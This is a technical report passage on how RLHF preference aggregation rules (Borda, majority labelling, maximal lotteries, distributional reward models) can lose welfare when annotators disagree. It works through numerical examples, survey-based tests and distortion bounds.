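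Noise helps only if annotators make more mistakes when the utility gap is small. If they instead make mistakes at a fixed rate, whatever the gap, medium wins 2/3 − e/3 of comparisons, where e is the error rate. That share stays above one half until e reaches one half, when the answers are coin flips.

Real annotators seem to make more mistakes on close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who repeated their comparisons were so inconsistent on pairs they had called "slightly better" that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also finds high inconsistency among qualified human evaluators when responses are complex and high-quality.

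Sharpness is harder to measure precisely enough. If the three types repeated all their comparisons, they would agree with themselves 74% of the time at a sharpness of 1 and 62% of the time at 0.5. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68%, but from only 75 cases, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. A developer couldn't determine which row of the table applies from a retest of that size.

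A developer who knows each annotator's type can use the noise to recover average utility. Shirali and colleagues have one annotator of each type label the same pair and keep only the unanimous answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of a unanimous vote for one response depend only on the sum of the three utility gaps. In the summary example, 73% of unanimous panels correctly choose long over medium, but only 9% of panels are unanimous. The researchers prove that with more than three types, any training loss of this kind that recovers average utility must discard the disagreements.

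They also tested the method on real chatbot conversations, with simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length responses. A reward model trained on about 160,000 anonymous labels correctly ordered 89.6% of test pairs by average utility. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. The gain is modest, and the test used the same noise model that the method assumes.

### Changing which responses are compared

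A second example from Shirali and colleagues has two equally common types and three responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A utility | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B utility | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average utility. Borda ranks it first when response 3 makes up 2% of the responses drawn for comparison and the other two are equally common. Raising response 3's share to 4% makes Borda rank response 1 first, although its average utility is 0.5 lower than response 2's.

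Response 2 wins 50.2% of its comparisons with response 1, but against response 3, response 1 wins 57.5% and response 2 only 52.0%. More comparisons with response 3 therefore favour response 1, which overtakes response 2 when response 3's share reaches about 3.7%. Collecting more labels wouldn't change this, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number. When all three responses are equally common, halving the sharpness from 1 to 0.5 puts response 2 back in first place.

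Majority labelling picks response 2 at any of these shares because response 2 beats both rivals. A Condorcet winner keeps its lead under any sampling shares, as long as every pair gets enough votes to establish its majority.

Sampling doesn't always affect Borda's ranking either. If one response does better than another against every possible opponent, changing how often those opponents appear can't reverse the order of the two. This is true of the medium summary in the example, so a developer can't correct that mistake by showing annotators a different mix of lengths.

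No single set of rewards can reproduce the vote shares of a mixed population. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training then finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often annotators compare it. If a single set of rewards fits all the shares exactly, the weights make no difference given enough data.

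A misfit can also arise when everyone agrees. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their example, three responses have utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for everyone, but the model is so restricted that it can make the second-best response more likely only by making the best one less likely. If annotators mostly compare the second-best response with the worst, training favours the second-best and lowers the model's expected utility. A calculation made for this report, assuming the other two pairs are equally common, shows that expected utility falls once that pair makes up more than about 65% of comparisons. Real language models are far more flexible, but they also can't set every response's probability independently.

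All the Borda results above assume that developers draw the two responses in a pair independently. If strong responses mostly face strong ones, a high win rate may only reflect weak opponents. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025) simulates this kind of pairing and finds that Borda does poorly because it measures local win rates. Borda and Bradley-Terry training are also no longer equivalent, because a fitted model accounts for each opponent's strength. The fitted model did best in the simulation whose data matched its assumptions. This correction is less reliable with mixed populations, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* shows that RLHF can lose its worst-case welfare guarantee when the sampling of the two responses is correlated.

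### An electric-car question and 1,518 others

Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center to test whether realistic disagreement produces these reversals. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned to neither party or refused to say (7%). They estimated each group's utility for each answer from how often the group chose it.

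Borda ranked "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Moving 20% of the sampling probability between answers changed Borda's top choice.

The researchers had picked this question as an illustration. They also searched 1,519 questions from 19 surveys for sampling shares that would change Borda's order from the one under equal shares. They found such shares for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer changed in 136 (9%). In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. The search looked for the smallest shift that would reverse any two answers, so an accidental shift of the same size would reverse them less often. The paper also notes that Borda and average utility agreed on most questions, perhaps because the political groups often gave similar answers.

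The survey gives realistic patterns of disagreement, but its utilities depend on strong assumptions. The method treats everyone in a political group as having the same utilities, so all disagreement within the group counts as noise. It also fixes the choice sharpness instead of measuring it. The survey asks respondents about their own next car, a choice that other respondents don't have to accept as they would a chatbot's response.

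### Near-duplicate responses

Language models generate many near-copies of the same answer, which changes the sampling shares without anyone intending it. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of copies depends on how the developer samples and filters responses. That number affects how often each answer serves as an opponent.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* uses a population of three types to prove that standard reward training is sensitive to such copies. The last row of the table adds an exact copy of response C, and a comparison between a response and itself counts as a tie.

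| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 40% of annotators | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Utility for 30% of annotators | 2.3 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Utility for the other 30% | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Average utility | 2.53 | 2.30 | 2.07 |
| Borda score | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Borda score after copying C | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

B beats C in 64% of comparisons, while A beats C in 45%. Adding a copy of C therefore gives B another opponent it usually beats and A another it usually loses to, so Borda's choice switches from A to B. The switch loses 0.23, or 9% of the achievable welfare. The copy also changes the result under majority labelling. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each response wins one contest before the copy is added. Afterwards B wins two and comes first.

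The paper proposes weighting each response by how distinctive it is. A response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, with distance measured between numerical representations of the text. Near-copies split roughly the share that one of them would have had alone. In the table's example, C and its copy would split C's original weight, which puts A back in first place. The researchers prove that adding a sufficiently close copy barely changes the rewards under this method, provided that annotators' utilities also change little between similar responses.

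The researchers tested the weights on the prompt "Describe Paris", using a language model to simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Ordinary training gave the highest rewards to descriptions of romance, but after the researchers added near-copies, it gave the highest rewards to descriptions of art. With the weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the rewards. The test covers one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers warn that it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

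A method can also be stable under copying without being accurate. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method still depends on how someone decides when two texts count as close. Even a perfect measure of closeness may give the wrong weights for welfare. If the three responses in the second example were equally distinctive, each would have a weight of one third, far above the 3.7% at which Borda switches to the worse response.

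### Which rules depend on noise or sampling

| Rule | Choice sharpness | Frequency of each response |
|---|---|---|
| Borda score | Can change the pick | Can change the pick |
| Majority labelling | Can change the pick | Can change the pick only if there is no Condorcet winner |
| Score averaging | No effect | No effect |

The table assumes enough labels to remove sampling error. Score averaging avoids both problems because a mean rating involves no opponents or comparisons, but it can still be distorted by differences in how people use the scale and by errors in the ratings.

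A simulation that compares these rules therefore has to vary the noise model and the sampling of responses as well as the utilities. Varying the noise means trying several levels of sharpness and at least one model in which errors don't depend on the utility gap. To vary the sampling, the designer can change how often each response appears, add near-copies and pair responses of similar quality. In the summary example, Borda's efficiency would be −200% in a simulation with the sharpness fixed at 1, and 100% in one with the sharpness fixed at 0.5.

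## Distributional reward models tested against known utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional reward models train on the same anonymous comparisons as a Bradley-Terry model, so two populations that give identical comparisons result in identical models. A test against known utilities can show what the predicted spread of utilities adds. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

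### Two designs and their training losses

The mean-and-variance design gives each response $a$ a bell curve of utilities with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ is the chance that a random draw from the first curve exceeds an independent draw from the second. When an annotator prefers $a$, the training loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

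where $\Phi$ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose that response A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap of 0.5 is 0.24 of the combined standard deviation, so the model predicts that 60% of annotators prefer A. The loss is 0.52 if an annotator chooses A and 0.91 if the annotator chooses B.

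The categorical design has a fixed list of utility levels $u_1 < \dots < u_n$ and predicts a probability $p_i(a)$ for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1. The loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i,j} p_i(a)\,p_j(b)\,h_{ij},$$

where $h_{ij}$ is 1 if level $i$ is above level $j$, 0 if it is below and one half if they are the same. Take three levels, 0, 0.5 and 1. A divisive response has a 60% probability of 1 and a 40% probability of 0, and a safe response always has 0.5. The model predicts that the divisive response wins 60% of comparisons.

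### From a distribution to a choice

With either design, the developer must reduce each distribution to a single number before choosing a response. Ranking by the mean is meant to maximise average utility. Ranking by a low quantile, such as the 1st percentile, gives priority to the annotators whom a response serves worst. In the bell-curve example, A has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is −3.65, compared with −0.66 for B. B ranks higher at every percentile below the 37th.

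The predicted mean can differ from average utility. In a bell curve the mean is also the median, so the formula gives A more than half the votes exactly when A has the higher mean. So if a mean-and-variance model reproduces the vote shares, ranking by its mean is the same as ranking by majority. In the population where 80% prefer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 6, this ranking picks A and loses 0.4. For the short, medium and long summaries at a choice sharpness of 1, it picks the medium one and loses 0.33, as majority labelling and Borda do.

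The design can improve on Bradley-Terry when utilities follow bell curves of different widths. Suppose that A and B mostly face opponents whose utilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A beats these opponents 69% of the time, and B beats them 76% of the time. If they make up more than 56% of the responses drawn for comparison, Borda picks B, for a welfare loss of 0.5. A correctly fitted mean-and-variance model still ranks A first.

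The categorical design has a different weakness, which is that its ranking by mean depends on how the developer spaces the levels. Its loss depends on the order of the levels but not on the distances between them, so moving the middle level in the example from 0.5 to 0.7 changes no prediction. The move does raise the safe response's mean to 0.7, above the divisive response's 0.6. A low quantile ranks the safe response first with either spacing.

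### What the 2023 experiments found

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested both designs in the hidden-type environment, where annotators disagree only about responses of 0.8 or above. The models correctly located the disagreement, predicting wide distributions for those responses. The paper does not report the welfare loss of any choice based on these predictions. The models also could not have learned average utility in general, because the comparisons don't show how much the enthusiasts stand to gain.

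The second test used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people had judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which standard applied, but in the original data the model could often infer it from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small language model, as the reward model.

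To measure safety, they collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe response. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the unsafe one, and how often it agreed with human judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Ranked by | Prefers unsafe response | Helpfulness accuracy |
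|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | Single reward | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | Single reward | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | Single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, both | 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both | 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

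The standard model ranked the unsafe response higher in 47 pairs. The categorical model did so in only 25 when it ranked responses by the 1st percentile of predicted reward, though its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. The improvement came from using the low quantile, since both distributional models ranked the unsafe response higher more often than the standard model did when they used the mean.

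The models' predictions also showed that the data mixed two standards. In the mean-and-variance model, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted utility with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone and 53% with both. The rest came from disagreement about the same response.

These results support using a low quantile as a safety filter, but they don't show that it raises average utility, because the test assumes that the safe response is always the right choice. When the data mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, a low quantile lets a bad score on harmlessness outweigh a good score on helpfulness, which is what a developer wants for jailbreaks. But it would also penalize a harmless response that a minority merely found annoying.

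### Does an unknown scale change the ranking?

Comparisons don't determine the zero point or scale of a mean-and-variance model. Fang and colleagues treat this as the main obstacle to interpreting the model, but it doesn't affect rankings by the mean, by any percentile, or by the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, applies the same increasing transformation to every response's value, so the order stays the same.

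Subtracting a multiple of the variance makes the ranking depend on the scale of the rewards. With a penalty of 0.1 times the variance, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.475. Doubling all the means and standard deviations changes the scores to 0.40 for A and 0.90 for B, which reverses the order. The scale also matters when a developer trains a language model on the rewards, because doubling them has the same effect as halving the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

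The spreads can remain uncertain even after the scale is fixed. If A and B swap standard deviations, the predicted vote stays at 60%, but A now has the higher 1st percentile. Only comparisons with other responses can show which of the two is divisive. For $n$ responses to one prompt, the model has $2n - 2$ free parameters once the scale is fixed, and the data contain $n(n-1)/2$ vote shares. A prompt needs at least four responses to have as many shares as free parameters. Datasets such as HelpSteer2 compare only two responses to a prompt, so the model has to infer the spreads from similar responses to other prompts.

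### When one trait affects several responses

Both designs assume that an annotator's utility for one response is independent of their utility for another. This assumption fails whenever a trait of the annotator affects both utilities. In the hidden-type environment, enthusiasts like all the divisive responses and sceptics dislike them all. The higher-utility response of two divisive ones wins 75% of comparisons, but a model that had the correct distribution for each response and drew the utilities independently would predict 62.5%.

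The mistake can also lead to attributing the disagreement to the wrong response. Suppose A and B are long answers and C is short. An annotator's taste for length adds the same amount to their utility for A and B. Across annotators, this amount has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Each response's utility also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | A (long) | B (long) | C (short) |
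|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| True standard deviation | 2.06 | 2.06 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation in an exact fit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| True 1st percentile | −3.80 | −4.30 | −0.36 |
| 1st percentile in the fit | −0.16 | −0.66 | −4.00 |

In error-free comparisons, 76% of annotators prefer A to B, 54% prefer A to C and 56% prefer C to B. A model that assumes independence can reproduce these shares exactly with the standard deviations in the third row. C then appears to be the divisive response, although annotators nearly agree about it. Ranking by the 1st percentile picks A under the model, whereas the true distributions favour C.

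More data of the same kind would not correct this. Subtracting each annotator's taste for length from that annotator's utility for all three responses leaves the gaps between responses unchanged, so every comparison stays the same. But the annotators would then agree about the long answers and differ about the short one. Even repeated comparisons from known annotators therefore can't show whether some people love long answers or some people hate short ones.

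The subtraction doesn't affect ranking by average utility, because it changes every response's average by the same amount. A percentile taken across annotators requires their levels of utility to be comparable, as well as the gaps. In the college-admissions example, suppose that leaving out the grant information gives everyone a utility of 0. Including it gives the high-income majority −1, so a low percentile favours leaving it out. If we instead set everyone's utility for including it to 0, without changing anyone's preferences, leaving it out gives low-income students $-g$, and a low percentile favours including it.

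Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dependence by adding a correlation $\rho$ between the two utilities, which changes the denominator in the loss to $\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\sigma_a\sigma_b}$. They set $\rho$ in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. Their version predicted annotators' choices with 66.4% accuracy on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2. The independent version reached 53.3% and 57.4%, and Bradley-Terry trained on majority labels reached 66.3% and 68.3%.

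The gain over the independent version may not come from the correlation, because the researchers also changed the loss to use ties and to distinguish slight from strong preferences. The share of ties is also only a rough guide to correlation, since annotators may call two responses equal because both are good.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured how often a model rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen undisputed one, so guessing gives 50%. Their mean-and-variance model reached 61.5% on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, while Bradley-Terry did slightly worse than guessing. A categorical model trained on individual 1-to-5 ratings did best on HelpSteer2, at 64.8%.

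Knowing which labels came from the same person would help with part of the problem. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous comparisons can reliably estimate how much the utility gap between two responses varies across annotators. Pairs of comparisons by the same person are enough to estimate this variation.

Saravanan and colleagues use repeated judgments to separate lasting disagreement from inconsistency. They measure how often two annotators disagree about a pair and how often one annotator answers differently when judging the same pair again, and attribute the difference between these rates to lasting disagreement. A distributional model trained on anonymous votes cannot tell the two apart, so ranking by a low quantile may penalise a response that annotators merely found hard to judge.

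### Fixing the scale with two quality labels

Fang and colleagues call their two quality labels anchors. If shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of annotators say that a response clears the low bar $\tau_1$ and the high bar $\tau_2$, the bell-curve assumption gives two equations for two unknowns. With $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, the solution is

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

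For example, with bars at −1 and 1, if 84% of annotators say that a response clears the low bar and 50% say that it clears the high one, then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0. The standard deviation is therefore 2 and the mean is 1, the same values as for A in the first example.

The solution does not use the comparisons. Anchors are coarse ratings, and they work only if annotators agree on the thresholds for each label. A harsh annotator and a lenient one could give different labels to a response they value equally.

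The researchers tested the method in a simulation with known rewards. They represented each prompt and response as a list of ten random numbers and used fixed formulas to calculate each response's true mean and standard deviation. They trained small neural networks on 10,000 examples, with five simulated votes per pair (the implementation notes list ten), and averaged the results over 20 runs. The model with anchors predicted choices more accurately than Bradley-Terry and the plain mean-and-variance model (Gaussian), and it recovered the true means and standard deviations better than the Gaussian model. It still outperformed the Gaussian model when the researchers corrupted 40% of the anchor labels.

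This simulation favours the method because the utilities follow bell curves and the votes follow the formula for independent draws. It therefore doesn't test what happens when a trait such as a taste for length affects several responses. With bell curves, the majority also always prefers whichever of two responses has the higher average utility, so majority labelling would have no welfare loss given enough votes. The researchers reported prediction accuracy and how closely the estimates tracked the true values, but not welfare loss, which they could have calculated from the known rewards.

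Fang and colleagues then trained reward models on four real datasets. Three contain human judgments, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, uses ten existing reward models in place of annotators. The table shows results for the reward models built on the smallest of the three language models they used. It gives their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

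| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 44.7% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 58.6% | 73.5% | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| Gaussian | 48.1% | 68.7% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| Gaussian with anchors from a reward model (Skywork) | 67.0% | 74.9% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| Gaussian with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.6% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 71.7% |
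| Gaussian with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.6% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

The plain Gaussian model beat Bradley-Terry trained on vote shares in only one of the four datasets, but with Skywork anchors it ranked first or tied for first in all four. The gaps on HelpSteer2 were smaller with the largest of the three language models, where Bradley-Terry scored 87.1%, Gaussian 88.2% and the anchored models 87.6% to 88.8%. On PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, the best anchored version of the smallest model led the best version without anchors by at most 1.2 points.

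The gains may come from useful information in the extra labels. Fixing the scale cannot explain them by itself, because accuracy on pairs doesn't depend on the scale. The labels came from a reward model or a language-model judge, and the Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself. The study doesn't compare its results with a Bradley-Terry model trained with the same labels. Copying the judge doesn't fully explain the gains either, because a medium-sized language model trained on HelpSteer3 with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 83.8%, more than the judge's own 81.7%.

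Because the anchors come from a judge, the standard deviations may also have little to do with disagreement among people. The formula requires the share of annotators who think a response meets each threshold, but the judge gives each response only one score. Any spread the model learns from these scores therefore reflects how they vary among similar responses.

### Do any tests measure welfare loss?

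*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent test of the predicted distributions. It compares them with repeated human ratings, using the individual ratings in HelpSteer2 put on a scale from 0 to 4. The model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a possible reward. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution that can have any shape, including several peaks.

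For helpfulness, ratings had to move an average of 0.80 points to turn the model's predicted distribution into the human one, compared with 1.03 points for a baseline that used the same overall distribution of ratings for every response. An error of 0.80 is still large on a five-level scale. For correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure but worse on two others. Human ratings also vary because people use the scale differently, so a good match doesn't show that the model has learned how utility varies.

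Wang and colleagues also tested a cautious decision rule, the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, for picking the best of several responses. It improved on the mean in all nine settings they reported, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Fang and colleagues found that picking responses by lower quantiles led to higher scores from a separate reward model. That model gives each response a single score, so a higher score doesn't mean a divided population would be better off.

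None of these language-model tests measures welfare loss, but research on other decisions comes closer. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) learns distributions of preferences for an assignment problem and evaluates both the predictions and the resulting assignments. Its baselines include assignments made with perfect knowledge of the true distributions, so the comparison shows how much of the remaining error comes from learning. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* calculates expected welfare on four preference datasets, including ones on kidney allocation and food donation, but it does so for mechanisms such as RLHF and letting a randomly chosen person decide.

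PersonalLLM could support a similar test of distributional reward models. Each prompt has about eight responses, and ten reward models that stand in for annotators score every response. If researchers treated those scores as comparable utilities, they could train each distributional model on the comparisons alone, use it to pick a response, and calculate how far that response's average score fell below the highest average.

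## Proved limits on welfare loss, in the worst case and on average

A simulation measures a rule's welfare loss only for the populations simulated, while a proof can cover every population that satisfies a stated assumption. Some proofs bound a rule's loss for the worst such population, and others bound its average loss over random utilities. These two kinds of bounds can rank the same rules in opposite orders.

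### What comparisons can guarantee

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 but can otherwise take any form. Each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model based on their own utilities, with the same choice sharpness β for everyone. The developer has unlimited annotators, drawn at random from the population. Gölz and colleagues judge each rule by its distortion, which is the largest ratio, across all such populations, of the best possible welfare to the welfare the rule achieves.

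Vote shares don't reveal average utilities because the logistic curve bends, but two straight lines enclose the curve. For a gap $d$ between 0 and 1, the curve $\sigma(\beta d) - \tfrac{1}{2}$ lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope $\beta/4$. It lies above the line joining its two ends, which has slope $\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. At a sharpness of 5 these slopes are 1.25 and 0.49. Negative gaps mirror positive ones. Averaging over annotators then gives, for any two responses,

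$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,W(x) - \left(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) W(y).$$

Suppose that $y$ is the best response and that $x$ wins at least half its comparisons with $y$. The left side is then at least zero, so $W(y)$ is at most $\kappa$ times $W(x)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the two slopes:

$$\kappa = \frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta) - 1/2} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

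The developer doesn't know which response is best, so this guarantee requires a choice that no response beats. A Condorcet winner meets this requirement, but when majorities form a cycle, every single response loses to another.

A maximal lottery solves this by choosing a response at random, with probabilities set so that its choice wins at least half the time on average against a response drawn by any other method. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a lottery always exists because it is the best strategy in a symmetric game between two players who each pick a response. If there is a strict Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it.

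The maximal lottery has a better guarantee than Borda but can still do worse for a particular population. In the near-duplicate example, where the three responses form a cycle, the lottery picks A and C 42.5% of the time each and B 15%, for an average utility of 2.30. An exact copy of C would only share C's probability. Before the copy is added, Borda picks A, which has an average utility of 2.53.

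Borda's guarantee is weaker because its winner only has to do well against a typical opponent. Write $\overline{W}$ for the average utility of the responses drawn for comparison and $\hat{y}$ for Borda's winner. Since $\hat{y}$ has a Borda score of at least one half, $\overline{W}$ is at most $\kappa W(\hat{y})$. Applying the inequality again to the scores of $\hat{y}$ and the best response gives

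$$W^* \;\le\; \kappa\,W(\hat{y}) + (\kappa - 1)\,\overline{W} \;\le\; \kappa^2\,W(\hat{y}).$$

The exact worst case for Borda is unknown, but Gölz and colleagues also construct populations that give a lower bound on it. The table lists values of their formulas.

| Choice sharpness | Chance of preferring a response worth 0 to one worth 1 | Maximal lottery, worst case | Borda, worst case is at least | Borda, worst case is at most |
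|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

The choice between the two rules hardly matters when annotators are very noisy. At a sharpness of 5, the lottery guarantees 39% of the best average utility, and Borda guarantees at least 16%. All the bounds on welfare loss grow without limit as annotators become more consistent.

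The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes between pairs of chatbots. Its voters have different tasks and tastes, so the top-ranked chatbot may not have the highest average utility. The leaderboard also shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often. This concerns Gölz and colleagues because a Bradley-Terry fit has no welfare guarantee under some correlated sampling schemes.

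### A minority that the votes cannot reveal

No rule can improve on $\kappa$ when each annotator supplies one comparison and there are many responses. The proof constructs a case in which the votes don't reveal the best response. At a sharpness of 5, suppose 2.5% of annotators give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the remaining 97.5% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. The minority almost always votes for the special response, and the majority votes against it only slightly more often than for it. These effects cancel, so annotators split evenly on every pair of responses.

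The special response has an average utility of about 0.025 and the others about 0.010, a ratio of 2.5. Since the votes don't reveal which response is special, no rule can reliably do better than guessing. With 100 responses, the average utility from guessing is 2.5 times lower than that of the best response. With three responses, the factor is only 1.7, because a guess is often right.

The welfare loss in this example is only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it approaches zero as the ratio approaches its limit. An original calculation shows that the loss is largest in a different population of the same kind, where the minority is 42% of annotators and the majority values the other responses at 0.35. The votes still split evenly and the ratio falls to 2.04, but choosing an ordinary response loses 0.21. This population is a greater concern for a developer who cares about the amount of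 welfare lost.

If annotators each judge several pairs, a rule might use the fact that the same people keep choosing the special response. The bound still applies to any rule that gives a Condorcet loser (a response that loses every majority contest) no more than an equal share of the probability. Making the other responses slightly more attractive to the majority turns the special response into a Condorcet loser, although it remains the best. Borda and maximal lotteries both avoid Condorcet losers, so the bound still applies to them. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator can identify the full mix of annotator types under some restrictions on the annotators' utilities. A rule that used this information could maximise average utility directly.

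### When training can move the model only a little

Nash learning from human feedback applies maximal lotteries to language models. It skips the reward model and trains the language model to win comparisons against any rival, usually by having it compete with versions of itself. If training could change the model without limit, its responses to each prompt would follow a maximal lottery.

Developers normally limit the change by penalising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. Gölz and colleagues treat this as a fixed limit and compare each method with the best model within it. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of $\kappa$ because the model it produces must not lose to any permitted model, including the best one. The distortion of ordinary RLHF, by contrast, can grow exponentially with β.

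Their construction, evaluated here at a sharpness of 10, has three kinds of response.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 99.955% of annotators | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for the other 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.10 | 0.00045 | 1.00 |
| Share of comparisons with C won | 0.035% | 0.050% | – |

Almost everyone prefers C to both A and B. The logistic curve is nearly flat at such large gaps, so the majority's preference for A over B hardly affects how often each one beats C. The tiny minority's support for B matters more, so B beats C slightly more often than A does. If C makes up more than 99.94% of the responses drawn for comparison, Borda ranks C first, B second and A last.

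This order does no harm if training can make the model produce C. But suppose the starting model produces A and B about equally often and C so rarely that no permitted change would make it common. Ordinary RLHF then trains the model to produce B, even though A's average utility is about 220 times B's. Nash learning compares A with B directly and chooses A because 73% of annotators prefer it.

The example depends on annotators mostly judging responses that the model almost never writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when annotators compare responses drawn from the starting model. For that case, they know of no population worse than those used to prove Borda's lower bound.

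Nash learning still gives every user the same mix of responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the mix depend on what a provider knows about the user. If half the users give two responses utilities of 1 and 0 and the other half give them 0 and 1, any common mix achieves an average utility of 0.5, but a model that recognises the groups achieves 1. The paper's algorithm learns from one comparison per user and approaches a distortion of $\kappa$ or better in every listed group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the model may produce, the group's distortion approaches 1.

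They tested the method on human ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare with held-out ratings. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The improvement depends on group membership being informative about preferences. If the two are unrelated, $\kappa$ is again the best possible guarantee.

### Every rule can do badly on average

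Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) prove in *Beyond the worst case* that distortion can remain high even when utilities are random instead of chosen to defeat the rule. They draw every utility independently from one distribution of non-negative numbers and give the rule everyone's full, honest ranking, with ties broken at random. Average distortion is the expected utility of the best response divided by the expected utility of the rule's pick, under the distribution that makes this ratio largest.

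Suppose that 2,764 annotators rank 100 responses, and each utility is 1 with a probability of 1 in 276,400 and otherwise 0. On average, the table of utilities then contains one 1. There is a 63% chance that it contains at least one, so the best response has an expected total utility of at least 0.63. An annotator who values a response ranks it first, but this ranking is hard to distinguish from thousands of random ones. The proof shows that no rule's pick has an expected total above 0.04, while a random pick has an expected total of 0.01. Average distortion is therefore at least 15, and it grows in proportion to the number of responses.

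Efficiency is also low, at no more than 5% for any rule. But the loss is less than 0.0004 per annotator, because the whole population can gain only about one unit of utility. As in the worst-case construction, the ratio can be large even when the decision has almost no effect on welfare.

When utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random pick has an average distortion of at most 2, because its expected utility is 0.5 and no response can exceed 1. A random pick also has zero efficiency by definition, so a low distortion doesn't show that a rule makes good use of the votes.

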